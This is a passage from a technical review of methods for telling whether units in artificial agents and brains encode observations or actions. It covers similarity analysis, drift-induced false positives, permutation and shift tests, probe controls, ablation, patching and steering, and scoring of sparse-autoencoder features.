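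$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \tilde{S}_{ij}\tilde{T}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde{S}_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde{T}_{ij}^2}},$$

where the tildes mean that each row and column has had its average subtracted. The result is 1 if the matrices have the same structure and 0 if they have nothing in common.

*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. One network learned four tasks: jumping gaps, searching a maze, climbing out of a bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. Its recurrent core learned to predict reward and passed its output to one to three recurrent policy layers, which chose the movements.

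Merel and colleagues divided the rat's behaviour into 50 clusters and compared the similarity matrices. Activity in the policy layers matched fast features of movement better than activity in the core did, while core activity matched slow features better than fast ones. Activity in both matched the rat's behaviour and posture better than it matched the forces its simulated muscles applied, even in the layer closest to the output. Policy activity for a given behaviour was fairly similar across tasks, whereas core activity differed.

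These results describe the layers well but do not show whether the policy layers encode observations or actions. The policy layers received joint angles and other body sensations directly, so a match with posture could reflect what the rat sensed about its body, what it was about to do, or both. An encoding model that separated past from upcoming movements would have been more informative.

Merel and colleagues also changed the activations during the two-tap task. Silencing 64 units of the last policy layer, by holding them at their average values, disrupted the spinning jump that the rat used to reach the ball. Silencing core units left the jump intact, though the rat sometimes missed the ball. Imposing the activity that normally accompanies a spin sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture. This worked more reliably in layers closer to the output, and in the core it mostly produced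 occasional dashes. The silencing tests covered only two trained networks, but they support the idea that the policy layers produce movements and the core helps direct them.

Similarity analysis cannot show which units carry a signal. Suppose one layer has a unit that equals the cue $c$ and a unit that equals the press $b$, and another layer has the units $(c+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c-b)/\sqrt{2}$. The similarity between any two conditions is $c_i c_j + b_i b_j$ in both layers, so the analysis gives the same result for both. Encoding models would show that each unit in the first layer encodes one variable and each unit in the second encodes both. This difference matters for editing a single unit, but not for what the next layer could read out, because a weighted sum can recover $c$ and $b$ from either layer.

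Demixed principal component analysis is a method for finding those weighted sums. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues first split the population's average activity into parts that depend on time alone, on the stimulus, on the decision, and on the combination of stimulus and decision. For each part, they then find the directions in activation space from which they can best reconstruct it. In recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two vibrations, the activity of single neurons depended on a mix of these variables, but almost every component depended on just one. The components captured nearly as much variance as ordinary principal components, which are computed without task information.

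Kobak and colleagues also checked whether the neurons fell into groups, such as stimulus neurons and decision neurons, and found a single cluster in all four datasets they analysed. Sorting such neurons into observation units and action units would impose categories that the population does not have, even though the two signals are easy to separate as directions in the population's activity.

The speed-detection experiment by Khilkevich and colleagues shows that analysing neurons as a population rather than individually can change the conclusion. Many of the neurons that responded to the pattern's speed were also active before a lick, so single-neuron tests would label them mixed. Outside the early visual areas, population responses to speed lay along the same direction as lick preparation, while activity during the lick itself moved into perpendicular directions. Evidence could therefore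 build up towards a lick in these neurons without causing one.

The demixing method gives every combination of stimulus and decision equal weight so that common combinations don't make the two variables look related. In an example by Kobak and colleagues, two unrelated variables correlate at 0.8 just because two of their four combinations have 100 data points and the other two have 10. Equal weighting requires some trials of every combination, which an agent that never makes errors can't provide. Variable timing can also distort the results. If the same brief response comes earlier on some trials or in some units than in others, principal components will include extra wave-like patterns that no unit produces. Kobak and colleagues therefore stretch each trial to line up its events before averaging. For an agent with variable reaction delays, researchers must again choose which events to align.

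## Ruling out false positives

All the tests described so far can give a positive result for a unit that encodes neither an observation nor an action. One cause is slow drift. An activation that drifts over hundreds of steps will often correlate by chance with another slow variable, such as the agent's position, and the correlation will look like strong evidence in an ordinary significance test.

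### Units that drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed how large this problem can be. An action value is the reward that an animal expects from a particular action. Many researchers had reported neurons that track action values in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning which actions to choose. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that chose between two actions, whose chances of reward changed from one block of trials to the next. After each trial, the learner updated the value of the action it had chosen by

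$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(R - Q_i),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. They then did what earlier researchers had done with real neurons. They estimated both action values from the choices and rewards, regressed each neuron's spike counts on them, and classified the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient was significant at the 5% level.

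This analysis was applied to 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, changing from trial to trial by random amounts unrelated to the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same percentage it detected among simulated neurons that did encode an action value. Without the drift, the figure was just under 10%, as expected from two tests at the 5% level.

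The activity of real neurons drifts enough to cause the same error. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired the simulated action values with recordings from unrelated experiments, and the analysis wrongly classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons. Studies of the striatum had classified 10% to 40% of neurons this way.

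The significance test fails because it assumes that trials are independent. If a drifting unit is unusually active on one trial, it will probably still be active on the next, so the next trial adds little evidence. Let $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ be the correlations between successive trials in two unrelated series. If these correlations fade steadily with distance, the variance of the measured correlation between the series is larger than the test assumes by a factor of about

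$$\frac{1+\rho_x\rho_y}{1-\rho_x\rho_y}.$$

If both correlations are 0.95, the factor is 19.5. A session of 174 trials, the average in the simulations, then carries about as much information as nine independent trials, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive roughly 65% of the time. If either correlation is zero, the factor is 1. A cue drawn at random on every trial is therefore safe to test even against a drifting unit, but position, expected reward and a rule that stays the same for a whole block are not. In the simulated rat, Merel and colleagues found that core units typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds and policy units over less than a second, so core units are more likely to produce false positives.

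Collecting more trials doesn't help. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks and found no fewer false positives. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied distance correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 that also detects nonlinear relationships. Its average between independent random walks was 0.51 for 50 steps and 0.50 for 5,000, while its average between the walks' random increments fell from 0.24 to 0.025. A common way to calibrate such a measure is to shuffle the time steps of one series and count how often the shuffled data give a value as high as the original. Shuffling removes the drift, so the shuffled values are far too low. Zhu and Xie proved that the probability that this test declares two independent random walks related approaches 1 as the series get longer.

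### Units that encode a related variable

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's other confound involves neurons that do encode something about the task. They simulated a learner that never computes action values. It stores a single number that determines its policy, the probability of choosing action 1, and directly adjusts that number after each reward. They fitted action values to the learner's choices and regressed the activity of simulated policy neurons on those values. The policy rises with the fitted value of action 1 and falls with that of action 2, so every policy neuron should have had two coefficients of opposite sign. Only 14% had two significant coefficients. Another 38% had exactly one, and the analysis classified them as action-value neurons. Adding the learner's choice to the regression reduced this share only to 36%.

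A coefficient that isn't significant may still differ from zero, which researchers can easily overlook when they sort hidden units into observation units and action units. Suppose a unit encodes the cue (an observation) and the press (an action) equally strongly, and each test independently has a 50% chance of detecting its effect. Half of such units will pass exactly one test and look like pure observation or pure action units. To claim that a unit encodes only the cue, researchers therefore need a confidence interval showing that any contribution from the press is small.

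Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed regressing activity on the sum and the difference of the two action values, which are uncorrelated if the values have equal variance. A policy neuron should correlate only with the difference, while an action-value neuron should correlate with both. They tested this in a simulated task that varied the reward probabilities randomly from trial to trial. They used those probabilities instead of the estimated values because the estimates still change slowly during learning. About 32% of the action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of the policy neurons and 0.2% of the random-walk neurons.

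The same method works for a cue $c$ and a press $b$, each coded as −1 or +1 and balanced between left and right. A pure cue unit should vary with both $c + b$ and $c - b$. But $c - b$ is zero whenever the agent responds correctly, so the test again depends on errors.

### The dispute over action values

To check whether drift had affected published results, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed recordings of 214 neurons from two areas of the rat basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The usual regression, with a 1% threshold, classified 32% as action-value neurons. They then regressed each neuron's activity on action values from other sessions, which it could not have been tracking, and tested whether the action values from its own session gave a stronger result. They did for only 3.6% of the neurons, compared with about 2% expected by chance. This test is less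 sensitive than the usual one, but in simulations it still detected 29% of genuine action-value neurons, so low sensitivity explains only a small part of the drop. They concluded that the evidence for action values in the striatum was inadequate, but did not conclude that the striatum lacks them.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a reanalysis of their own recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus of 27 rats. They used four tests:

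- Session permutation is Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's comparison with behaviour from other sessions.
- The pseudosession test replaces the other sessions with behaviour simulated by a learning model fitted to the same rat.
- Phase randomisation splits a neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The result fluctuates as strongly as the original at every timescale but peaks at different times.
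- A variant of phase randomisation also preserves the distribution of spike counts.

All four tests gave false positives at about the expected 5% rate on simulated neurons. In the real data, the last three found more action-value neurons than chance would produce in every region except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found somewhat fewer, but still more than chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum.

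Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. The better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the action values in one session resembled those in another or their mirror image. The activity of a genuine action-value neuron would therefore also match action values from other sessions. This is plausible, but phase randomisation, a more lenient test, assumes that a neuron's fluctuations have the same statistics throughout the session, which isn't true of a random walk. The firing rates of Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons kept 80% of any deviation from one trial to the next, so only about 11% was left after ten trials. Their simulations therefore don't show that phase randomisation would work under stronger drift. The signals that passed session permutation are the strongest evidence that drift is not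 the whole explanation.

It is less clear what these signals encode. In Shin and colleagues' data, most neurons that correlated with an action value also correlated with the sum or the difference of the two values. Depending on the region, between 0% and 22.7% correlated with an action value alone. Neurons showed a similar mixture in a monkey experiment that randomised the values from trial to trial, so drift could not have produced false correlations. Shin and colleagues conclude that individual neurons combine several variables in varying proportions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had argued that researchers must first define which combinations $aQ_1 + bQ_2$ count as an action value, and Shin and colleagues' reply doesn't settle which ones do.

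### A procedure for hidden units

The same remedies work for the hidden units of an artificial agent:

1. **Record independent episodes.** Reset the environment and the hidden state before each episode and use a new random seed. If the task has blocks, randomise their order and length so that episodes don't resemble one another.
2. **Test each unit against behaviour from other episodes.** Compute a score for how well the unit's activation matches the events of its own episode, such as a regression coefficient or a held-out $R^2$, and average it over all episodes. Then randomly reassign the events of each episode to the activations of another, and recompute the average. Repeat this $B$ times. If $k$ of the reassignments score at least as high as the real pairing, the p-value is $(1+k)/(B+1)$.
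3. **Shift the series in time if there are too few episodes.** Compare the activations with the events at the correct time and at many earlier and later times.
4. **Treat each episode as one data point.** Average the activation, or compute a single coefficient, within each episode, and base the standard error on the variation between episodes.
5. **Correct for the number of units tested.**

Reassigning whole episodes preserves the drift within each series and breaks only the link between the series. A unit that follows either observations or actions will pass, so the test can't show which one the unit encodes. In *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021), Harris extends the method to a third variable. This makes it possible to test whether a unit's activation is easier to predict from the actions in its own episode than from those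 in another, after accounting for the observations in both episodes.

*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes time shifts as a restricted form of permutation that keeps the order within each series. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, worked out how to use them without exceeding the stated error rate. Take the central part of one series and compare it with the other series at every shift from $-N$ to $N$ steps. Let $m$ be the number of shifts, including zero, that score at least as high as the unshifted data. If the two series are independent, then

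$$P(m \le M) \le \frac{M}{N+1}.$$

With $N = 19$, the unshifted score must be the highest of all 39 scores to be significant at the 5% level. Harris tried this on simulated series that switched between two states at random. The test gave 10 false positives in 1,000 independent pairs and detected the relationship in 869 of 1,000 related pairs. At least one of the series must be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. A hidden unit's activity is often not stationary just after a reset, so it's safer to shift the events if their statistics are steady. If the unit responds several steps after an event, the score should allow for that delay, and $N$ may need to be larger.

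Averaging by episode works because chance correlations differ in sign from one episode to the next. According to Zhu and Xie, the ordinary correlation between two long, independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49. The average over 200 episodes has a standard deviation of only 0.035. But a trend that recurs in every episode doesn't average out. If a unit counts steps within each episode and the agent always walks from left to right, the unit will correlate with position in every episode. Reassigning episodes detects this false positive, because the unit will correlate just as well with the agent's position in other episodes.

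Testing many units requires a correction for the number of tests. A layer of 128 units tested at the 5% level should produce about six false positives by chance. A well-known 2009 study showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without this correction, found "active" brain regions. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00039 here. A permutation test needs at least 2,559 reassignments to produce a p-value that low. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,k/n$, and accepts the units up to that rank. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted units are then false positives, provided the tests are independent or positively related.

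These precautions are much easier to take with artificial agents than with animals. Experimenters usually record a neuron in a single session, so they can compare that session only with the others they have. A hidden unit is present in every episode, and a simulator can produce thousands of episodes overnight. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists their first advantage as access to the responses of all neurons to arbitrarily many stimuli. Freezing an agent's weights also eliminates drift from learning, and the agent does not get tired or thirsty.

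Artificial units are, however, more prone to false positives than real neurons in one respect. Shin and colleagues' simulated firing rates had a correlation of 0.8 between successive trials, but random spiking reduced this to about 0.2 in the spike counts, as in their real neurons. An artificial unit's activation usually has no such noise to weaken the correlation that drift produces.

### Elapsed time as a hidden third variable

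A unit can also pass all of these tests because it follows a third variable that is genuinely linked to both the observations and the actions. For example, Deverett and colleagues trained agents on a timing task. A "ready" cue flashed on a screen, and a "set" cue followed 10 to 100 frames later. The agent then had to wait for the same interval again before moving its gaze to a target.

An agent with 128 LSTM units did this almost perfectly. The main component of the units' activity rose from the "ready" cue to the "set" cue and then fell, returning to its starting level when the interval had passed a second time. Suppose one unit counts in exactly this way. If the interval is $T$ frames, its activation $t$ frames after the "ready" cue is

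$$x(t) = \begin{cases} t & \text{before the "set" cue} \\ 2T - t & \text{after it.}\end{cases}$$

Before the "set" cue, a counter unit's activation curves from all trials coincide when aligned to the "ready" cue, so the unit looks observation-locked. After "set", its activation equals the number of frames left until the eye movement, so the curves coincide when aligned to that action and the unit looks action-locked. An encoding model without a predictor for time would attribute the activation before "set" to the "ready" cue and the activation after it to the coming action. In trials where "set" never comes, a counter should keep rising even though nothing on the screen changes and no action is due.

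Deverett and colleagues also trained a feedforward agent, which had no recurrent layer and could respond only to the current frame. It learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the "ready" cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path until the "set" cue, then switched to a second path that led to the target. The agent thus used the position of its gaze to keep time. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", meaning that the agent uses its own effects on its surroundings as a memory.

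A probe could probably read the elapsed time from the feedforward agent's hidden units, which would wrongly suggest an internal clock. If the encoding model included only the two cues as observations, past eye movements would explain much of the remaining activation, because they determine where the agent is looking. The researcher would then report an efference copy, even though the network has no memory in which to store one. Giving the encoding model the whole frame, or at least the gaze position, should correct this error. The researcher could also move the gaze to a later point on the path. The feedforward agent should then finish early, while the recurrent agent's count should be largely unaffected.

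### Controls for probes

A probe can accurately predict the press from a layer that encodes only the cue, because the press usually matches the cue. The controls in the table show where a probe's accuracy comes from.

| Control | What a high score on the control would mean |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels between episodes and retrain the probe | The probe exploits drift or a trend common to all episodes, or test data have leaked into training |
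| Train the probe on an untrained network of the same design | The architecture passes the information along without having learned to |
| Train the probe on the raw observations | The variable was already available in the input |
| Use a smaller probe or fewer training examples | The information is easy to read out, so the probe is probably not computing it |

If the probe targets a memory or a plan, the raw input has to include earlier observations and any past actions that the network receives. Even then, a powerful probe can learn to compute the press from an image of the cue, so researchers often use only linear probes. But a simple probe may miss a code that the network uses.

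Probes can score surprisingly high even on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment in which linear probes on BERT, a language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activation, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

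The p-value for this comparison uses the same formula as the permutation test, with the random networks in place of the reassigned episodes. Twenty random networks are enough to reach 0.048, and none of them needs training when the test is of a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them. The rotation doesn't affect the performance of a linear probe without a weight penalty, but it does change the individual units. If as many "cue units" appear in the rotated layer as in the original, the layer carries the cue, but its individual units have no special role in carrying it.

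A probe that scores no higher on a trained network than on an untrained one doesn't show that the agent ignores the information. Deverett and colleagues trained a version of their timing agent whose LSTM weights stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the network learned. It performed as well as the fully trained agent, so the random recurrent layer must have kept enough information about the past for the other layers to track elapsed time.

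### The microprocessor objection

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) raised a broader objection. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the results were correct.

A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none was directly related to it. Because the screen is the chip's output, an analyst might have wrongly concluded that these transistors encoded the chip's actions. Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors' activity and the pixel's brightness both varied with the stage of the game, which would make this another case of a hidden third variable. They also disabled transistors one at a time. Disabling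 1,565 of them had no effect, disabling 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and disabling the other 385 stopped only some of the games. Those 385 perform simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, that only some of the games happened to need, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The controls in this section might have caught the first error but not the second. The simulated chip ran the opening of three games without player input, so experimenters had no independent episodes to swap and could not vary the screen separately from the stage of the game. Experimenters who study an agent can do both. The second error would be in how one describes the effects of disabling transistors, since the effects themselves were real and repeatable. Jonas and Kording note that a task that isolates a single operation could have given more meaningful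 results.

Merel and colleagues, who used such methods on their simulated rat, call the supposed failure "partly a misdirection". Neuroscientists developed these methods to study sensation and action in brains, often with particular kinds of architecture in mind. A processor is not that kind of system, but a recurrent network that learns to control a body is arguably much closer. This is a reason to expect the methods to work better on agents, though any particular result could still be wrong.

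The two sides also set different standards. Jonas and Kording wanted the methods to recover the chip's organisation, from transistors to adders to registers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a network's decision-making as understood if knowing its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By this standard, classifying a unit as an observation unit or an action unit is useful if it lets people correctly predict what changing the unit will do, even if they don't understand the rest of the network.

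Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are known. Tracr compiles a written program into a transformer, but the resulting weights look nothing like those of a trained network, so a method might do well on one and badly on the other. The later *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers that also implement known algorithms, but whose weights and activations resemble those of ordinary trained models. A simpler check is to add invented units to a recording from the agent under study: one that copies the cue, one that copies the press, a counter and a random walk. If the analysis labels the random walk an action unit, its other labels can't be trusted either.

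## Testing what drives a unit and what the unit drives

A unit can pass every test described so far and still have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose two units in the cue-and-button network have the same inputs and input weights, and both become active before a right press, but the policy takes input from only one of them. Their activations are identical on every trial, so alignment gives them the same slope and an encoding model gives them the same coefficients. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this kind of unused signal to a scoreboard, which changes with every goal but doesn't affect the match. The researcher can find out which unit the agent uses by changing each unit's activation and checking whether the press changes.

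### An input test and an output test

A full causal test has two parts. The input test changes the observation, holds the action fixed and measures the unit's activation. The output test changes the unit's activation, holds the observation fixed and measures the action.

"Holding the action fixed" can mean two things. In a replay, the experimenter can substitute a right cue for a left one and make the agent wait exactly as it did in the recording. This fixes the actions the agent executes, but the network can still plan a different press, so a unit that prepares the press will change along with a unit that stores the cue. To control for the planned press, the experimenter needs the agent trained on both rules (matching button for a blue border, opposite button for a red one). Let $\bar x(c, r)$ be the unit's average activation on correct trials with cue $c$ and border $r$. The effect of the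 cue is

$$D = \tfrac12\big[\bar x(\text{right},\text{blue}) - \bar x(\text{left},\text{blue}) + \bar x(\text{right},\text{red}) - \bar x(\text{left},\text{red})\big].$$

If a unit is +1 for right cues and −1 for left ones, both differences are 2 and $D$ is 2. If it is instead +1 before right presses and −1 before left ones, the differences are 2 and −2, and $D$ is 0. A unit that encodes only the border also has a $D$ of 0.

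For the output test, let $\lambda = \ln[\pi(\text{right})/\pi(\text{left})]$ be the log-odds that the policy gives to a right press. The experimenter sets the unit first to its typical value before right presses, $x_R$, and then to its typical value before left presses, $x_L$:

$$E = \lambda(\text{unit set to } x_R) - \lambda(\text{unit set to } x_L).$$

Log-odds are better than a count of presses because a change can shift the probabilities without changing which press is the more likely. The two tests have four possible outcomes:

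| Changing the cue moves the unit | Changing the unit moves the press | What the unit could be |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A memory of the cue that the policy uses |
| Yes | No | A memory of the cue that the policy does not use |
| No | Yes | Preparation of the press, or a standing preference for one button |
| No | No | A clock, a record of an earlier press, or an unread copy of the planned press |

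Experimenters should run the output test separately for each border, because the border should change the effect of a cue memory but not that of a press preparation. Pushing a cue memory towards "right" should favour the right button under a blue border and the left button under a red one, whereas pushing a press preparation towards "right" should favour the right button under both.

Finding no effect in the output test is weaker evidence than finding one. If a unit holds the cue from step 13 to step 15 and other units hold it after that, changing the first unit at step 19 will have no effect, even though the agent depended on it earlier. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test at every step between cue and press.

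### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers change units in three main ways. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a constant, usually zero or the unit's average over many trials. Patching replaces it with the value the same unit had in another run, such as one with the opposite cue. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. If the direction lies along a single unit, steering adds a number to that unit's activation.

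The three methods can give different impressions of the same unit. Suppose units $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both +1 after a right cue and −1 after a left cue, and the log-odds of a right press are $2(x_1 + x_2)$. The table shows what happens after a right cue if the experimenter changes only $x_1$.

| Change | Value of $x_1$ | Log-odds of a right press | Probability of a right press |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 98% |
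| Ablation | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Patching from a left-cue run | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Steering by −3 | −2 | −2 | 12% |

$x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute equally, but if the agent always takes the most probable action, ablation suggests that $x_1$ doesn't matter and steering suggests that it controls the press.

Ablation underestimates a unit's importance when other units carry the same information. It can also make a unit that encodes nothing look important. A unit that stays near 5 on every trial might raise the probability of pressing either button, so setting it to zero could stop the agent from pressing at all. Setting the unit to its average avoids this error, but the average can be a value the unit never normally takes, as with $x_1$, whose average is 0. An ablation that completely disrupts the agent's behaviour is also hard to interpret, as it was in Jonas and Kording's chip.

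Patching gives the unit a value it really takes, but that value may not occur together with the values of the other units. For example, no real trial produces $x_1$ at −1 with $x_2$ at +1. It is also a mistake to patch too much. The policy computes the press from $h_{19}$, so replacing all of $h_{19}$ with the state from another run always transfers that run's press probabilities. This is true of any recurrent agent, so it doesn't show where the network stores the cue. The two runs should also have the same delay, or the patch may carry over elapsed time as well as the cue. If other units restore the original value one step later, the experimenter has to hold the patched value in place until the press.

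Steering can produce effects that the unit never has in practice, because a large enough push to almost any unit connected to the output will change the press. The push should therefore stay within the unit's normal range. Comparing the steering direction with random directions of the same length also helps, and this comparison exposed the weakness of Okcu and colleagues' steering. Even a realistic push may work only in some situations, as with the imposed spins in Merel and colleagues' simulated rat.

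### Weak correlations in a working controller

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, compared correlation with ablation in agents trained on three control tasks: swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart and then balancing it, swinging up a pendulum, and balancing a pole on a cart from an upright start. A feedforward network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units chose the actions. Meyes and colleagues set blocks of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode and correlated the activation of each remaining unit with the agent's actions.

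In the intact agent for the cart-and-pole swing-up, most units correlated only weakly with the action. When the researchers zeroed units 100 to 119 of the first layer, the correlations rose and the agent failed the task. When zeroing another block of 20 units left the correlations near their original values, the agent's total reward almost always stayed near its original value too. The exception was units 270 to 289, where zeroing also made the agent fail. The paper describes the correlations in this case inconsistently, reporting a general increase in one place and an unusually low mean and variance in another.

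In the other tasks, higher correlations didn't always accompany worse performance. In the balancing task, only agents with weak correlations earned high rewards. In the pendulum task, the pattern was reversed, and some ablations that strengthened the correlations also raised the reward above that of the intact agent. Meyes and colleagues suggest that some units may play competing roles, so that removing one side helps.

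If many units share control of the action, each should correlate with it only weakly. When the action is the sum of $N$ independent units with equal variance, each unit's correlation with the action is $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.05 for 400 units. A unit that only copies the action has a correlation of 1. Ranking units by correlation and calling the top ones "action units" would therefore pick the copy and miss the 400 units that produce the action.

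Meyes and colleagues found some evidence of shared control. They plotted the activations of the whole first layer in two dimensions. While the agent balanced the pole, the layer alternated between two distinct states, one for each direction of the cart. The direction was therefore visible in the layer as a whole, though barely visible in single units.

The higher correlations also don't show that the surviving units took on new roles. Units in the same layer of a feedforward network don't feed into one another, so if the zeroing came after the layer's normalisation step, the remaining first-layer units responded to any given observation exactly as before. In that case, the correlations must have risen because the damaged network computed different actions and the agent got into different situations. A correlation between a unit and an action depends partly on how the agent behaved during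 the recording.

Meyes and colleagues studied only a single agent on three tasks. Even their smallest ablations removed 15 to 20 units at once, so they can't show what any one unit does. But the results still show that a strong correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a unit to control an action.

### Input and output scores for language-model features

In a transformer language model, each token (a word or part of a word) has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, the input test checks which tokens activate it, and the output test checks which tokens it makes more probable.

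Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define a score for each. Both scores start with the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's direction by $W_U$ as though the remaining layers did not exist. The 20 tokens with the highest results form a list $K$. Let $T$ be the set of tokens that activate the feature most strongly in a sample of 20 to 100 sentences. The input score is the fraction of these tokens that are also in the list:

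$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in K\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They then find the highest-ranked token from $K$ in the model's prediction, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

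They scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. A feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, while strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

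Features rarely scored high on both measures, but they may still often link inputs to outputs. Both scores use the same list of tokens, so a feature can score high on both only if it promotes the tokens that activate it. A feature that responded to "primary" and promoted "school" would clearly link an input to an output, but its input score would be zero. An equivalent test in the cue-and-button task would require a unit to respond to the cue and then make the cue appear again.

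The output score helps to choose features for steering. Without a filter, texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Restricting the sample to features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size gave no improvement. Part of this result follows from the score's definition, because the score measures whether steering promotes tokens from the list.

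AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. Removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the larger model's benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. AxBench's earlier results for sparse autoencoders were 0.191 and 0.140, so in layer 31 most of the improvement over the earlier result came from something other than the filter. Telling the model what to write about scored above 1.07 in both comparisons.

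### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate both sides of a feature's role without running the model on any text. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for each feature that determines when it activates, the encoder vector $e_i$, and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream, the decoder vector $d_i$. Liu and Deng compare the encoder vector with the model's token embeddings $W_E$ and the decoder vector with the unembedding matrix:

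$$\text{tokens that activate it: } e_i W_E^\top, \qquad \text{tokens it promotes: } \text{norm}(d_i)\, W_U.$$

Each product gives one score per token. Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominate the scores.

In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent input tokens were common in the first layers and nearly absent after the first third of the network. Coherent output tokens were almost absent at the start, but more than half the features had them by the last layer. In the two Gemma-2 models, coherent tokens of both kinds were common in early and late layers and less common in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its features' encoder and decoder vectors are similar, so its weights can't separate input from output. This pattern fits what Arad and colleagues found in the same models, where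 input features appeared in early layers, output features in late layers, and few of either in between.

These patterns matter more than the percentages. Stricter criteria reduced the average share of semantic features in the larger Gemma model from 50.5% to 10.0% but hardly changed how the share varied across layers.

A feature without coherent tokens may instead influence attention, the mechanism by which one token position reads information from others. At each position, an attention head computes a query, which determines what that position looks for, and a key, which determines which queries will find it. Liu and Deng project each decoder vector through the query and key weights of every head in the next layer. The attention score between feature $i$ as a query and feature $j$ as a key is

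$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. From these scores they simulate how each feature would divide its attention. They call a feature a query specialist if more than 95% of its attention in some head goes to ten other features. A key hub is a feature that receives more than 25% of the attention, on average, of the ten queries most drawn to it.

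Such features could fail both the input test and the output test even when the agent depends on them. For example, a transformer agent might read the cue from its context only when it presses, and use one feature to find the frame that contains the cue, whichever side the cue is on. Switching the cue from left to right would not change this feature. Removing the feature would make the press less accurate without favouring either button. The effect averaged over left and right cues would then be zero, so it helps to measure accuracy as well as $E$.

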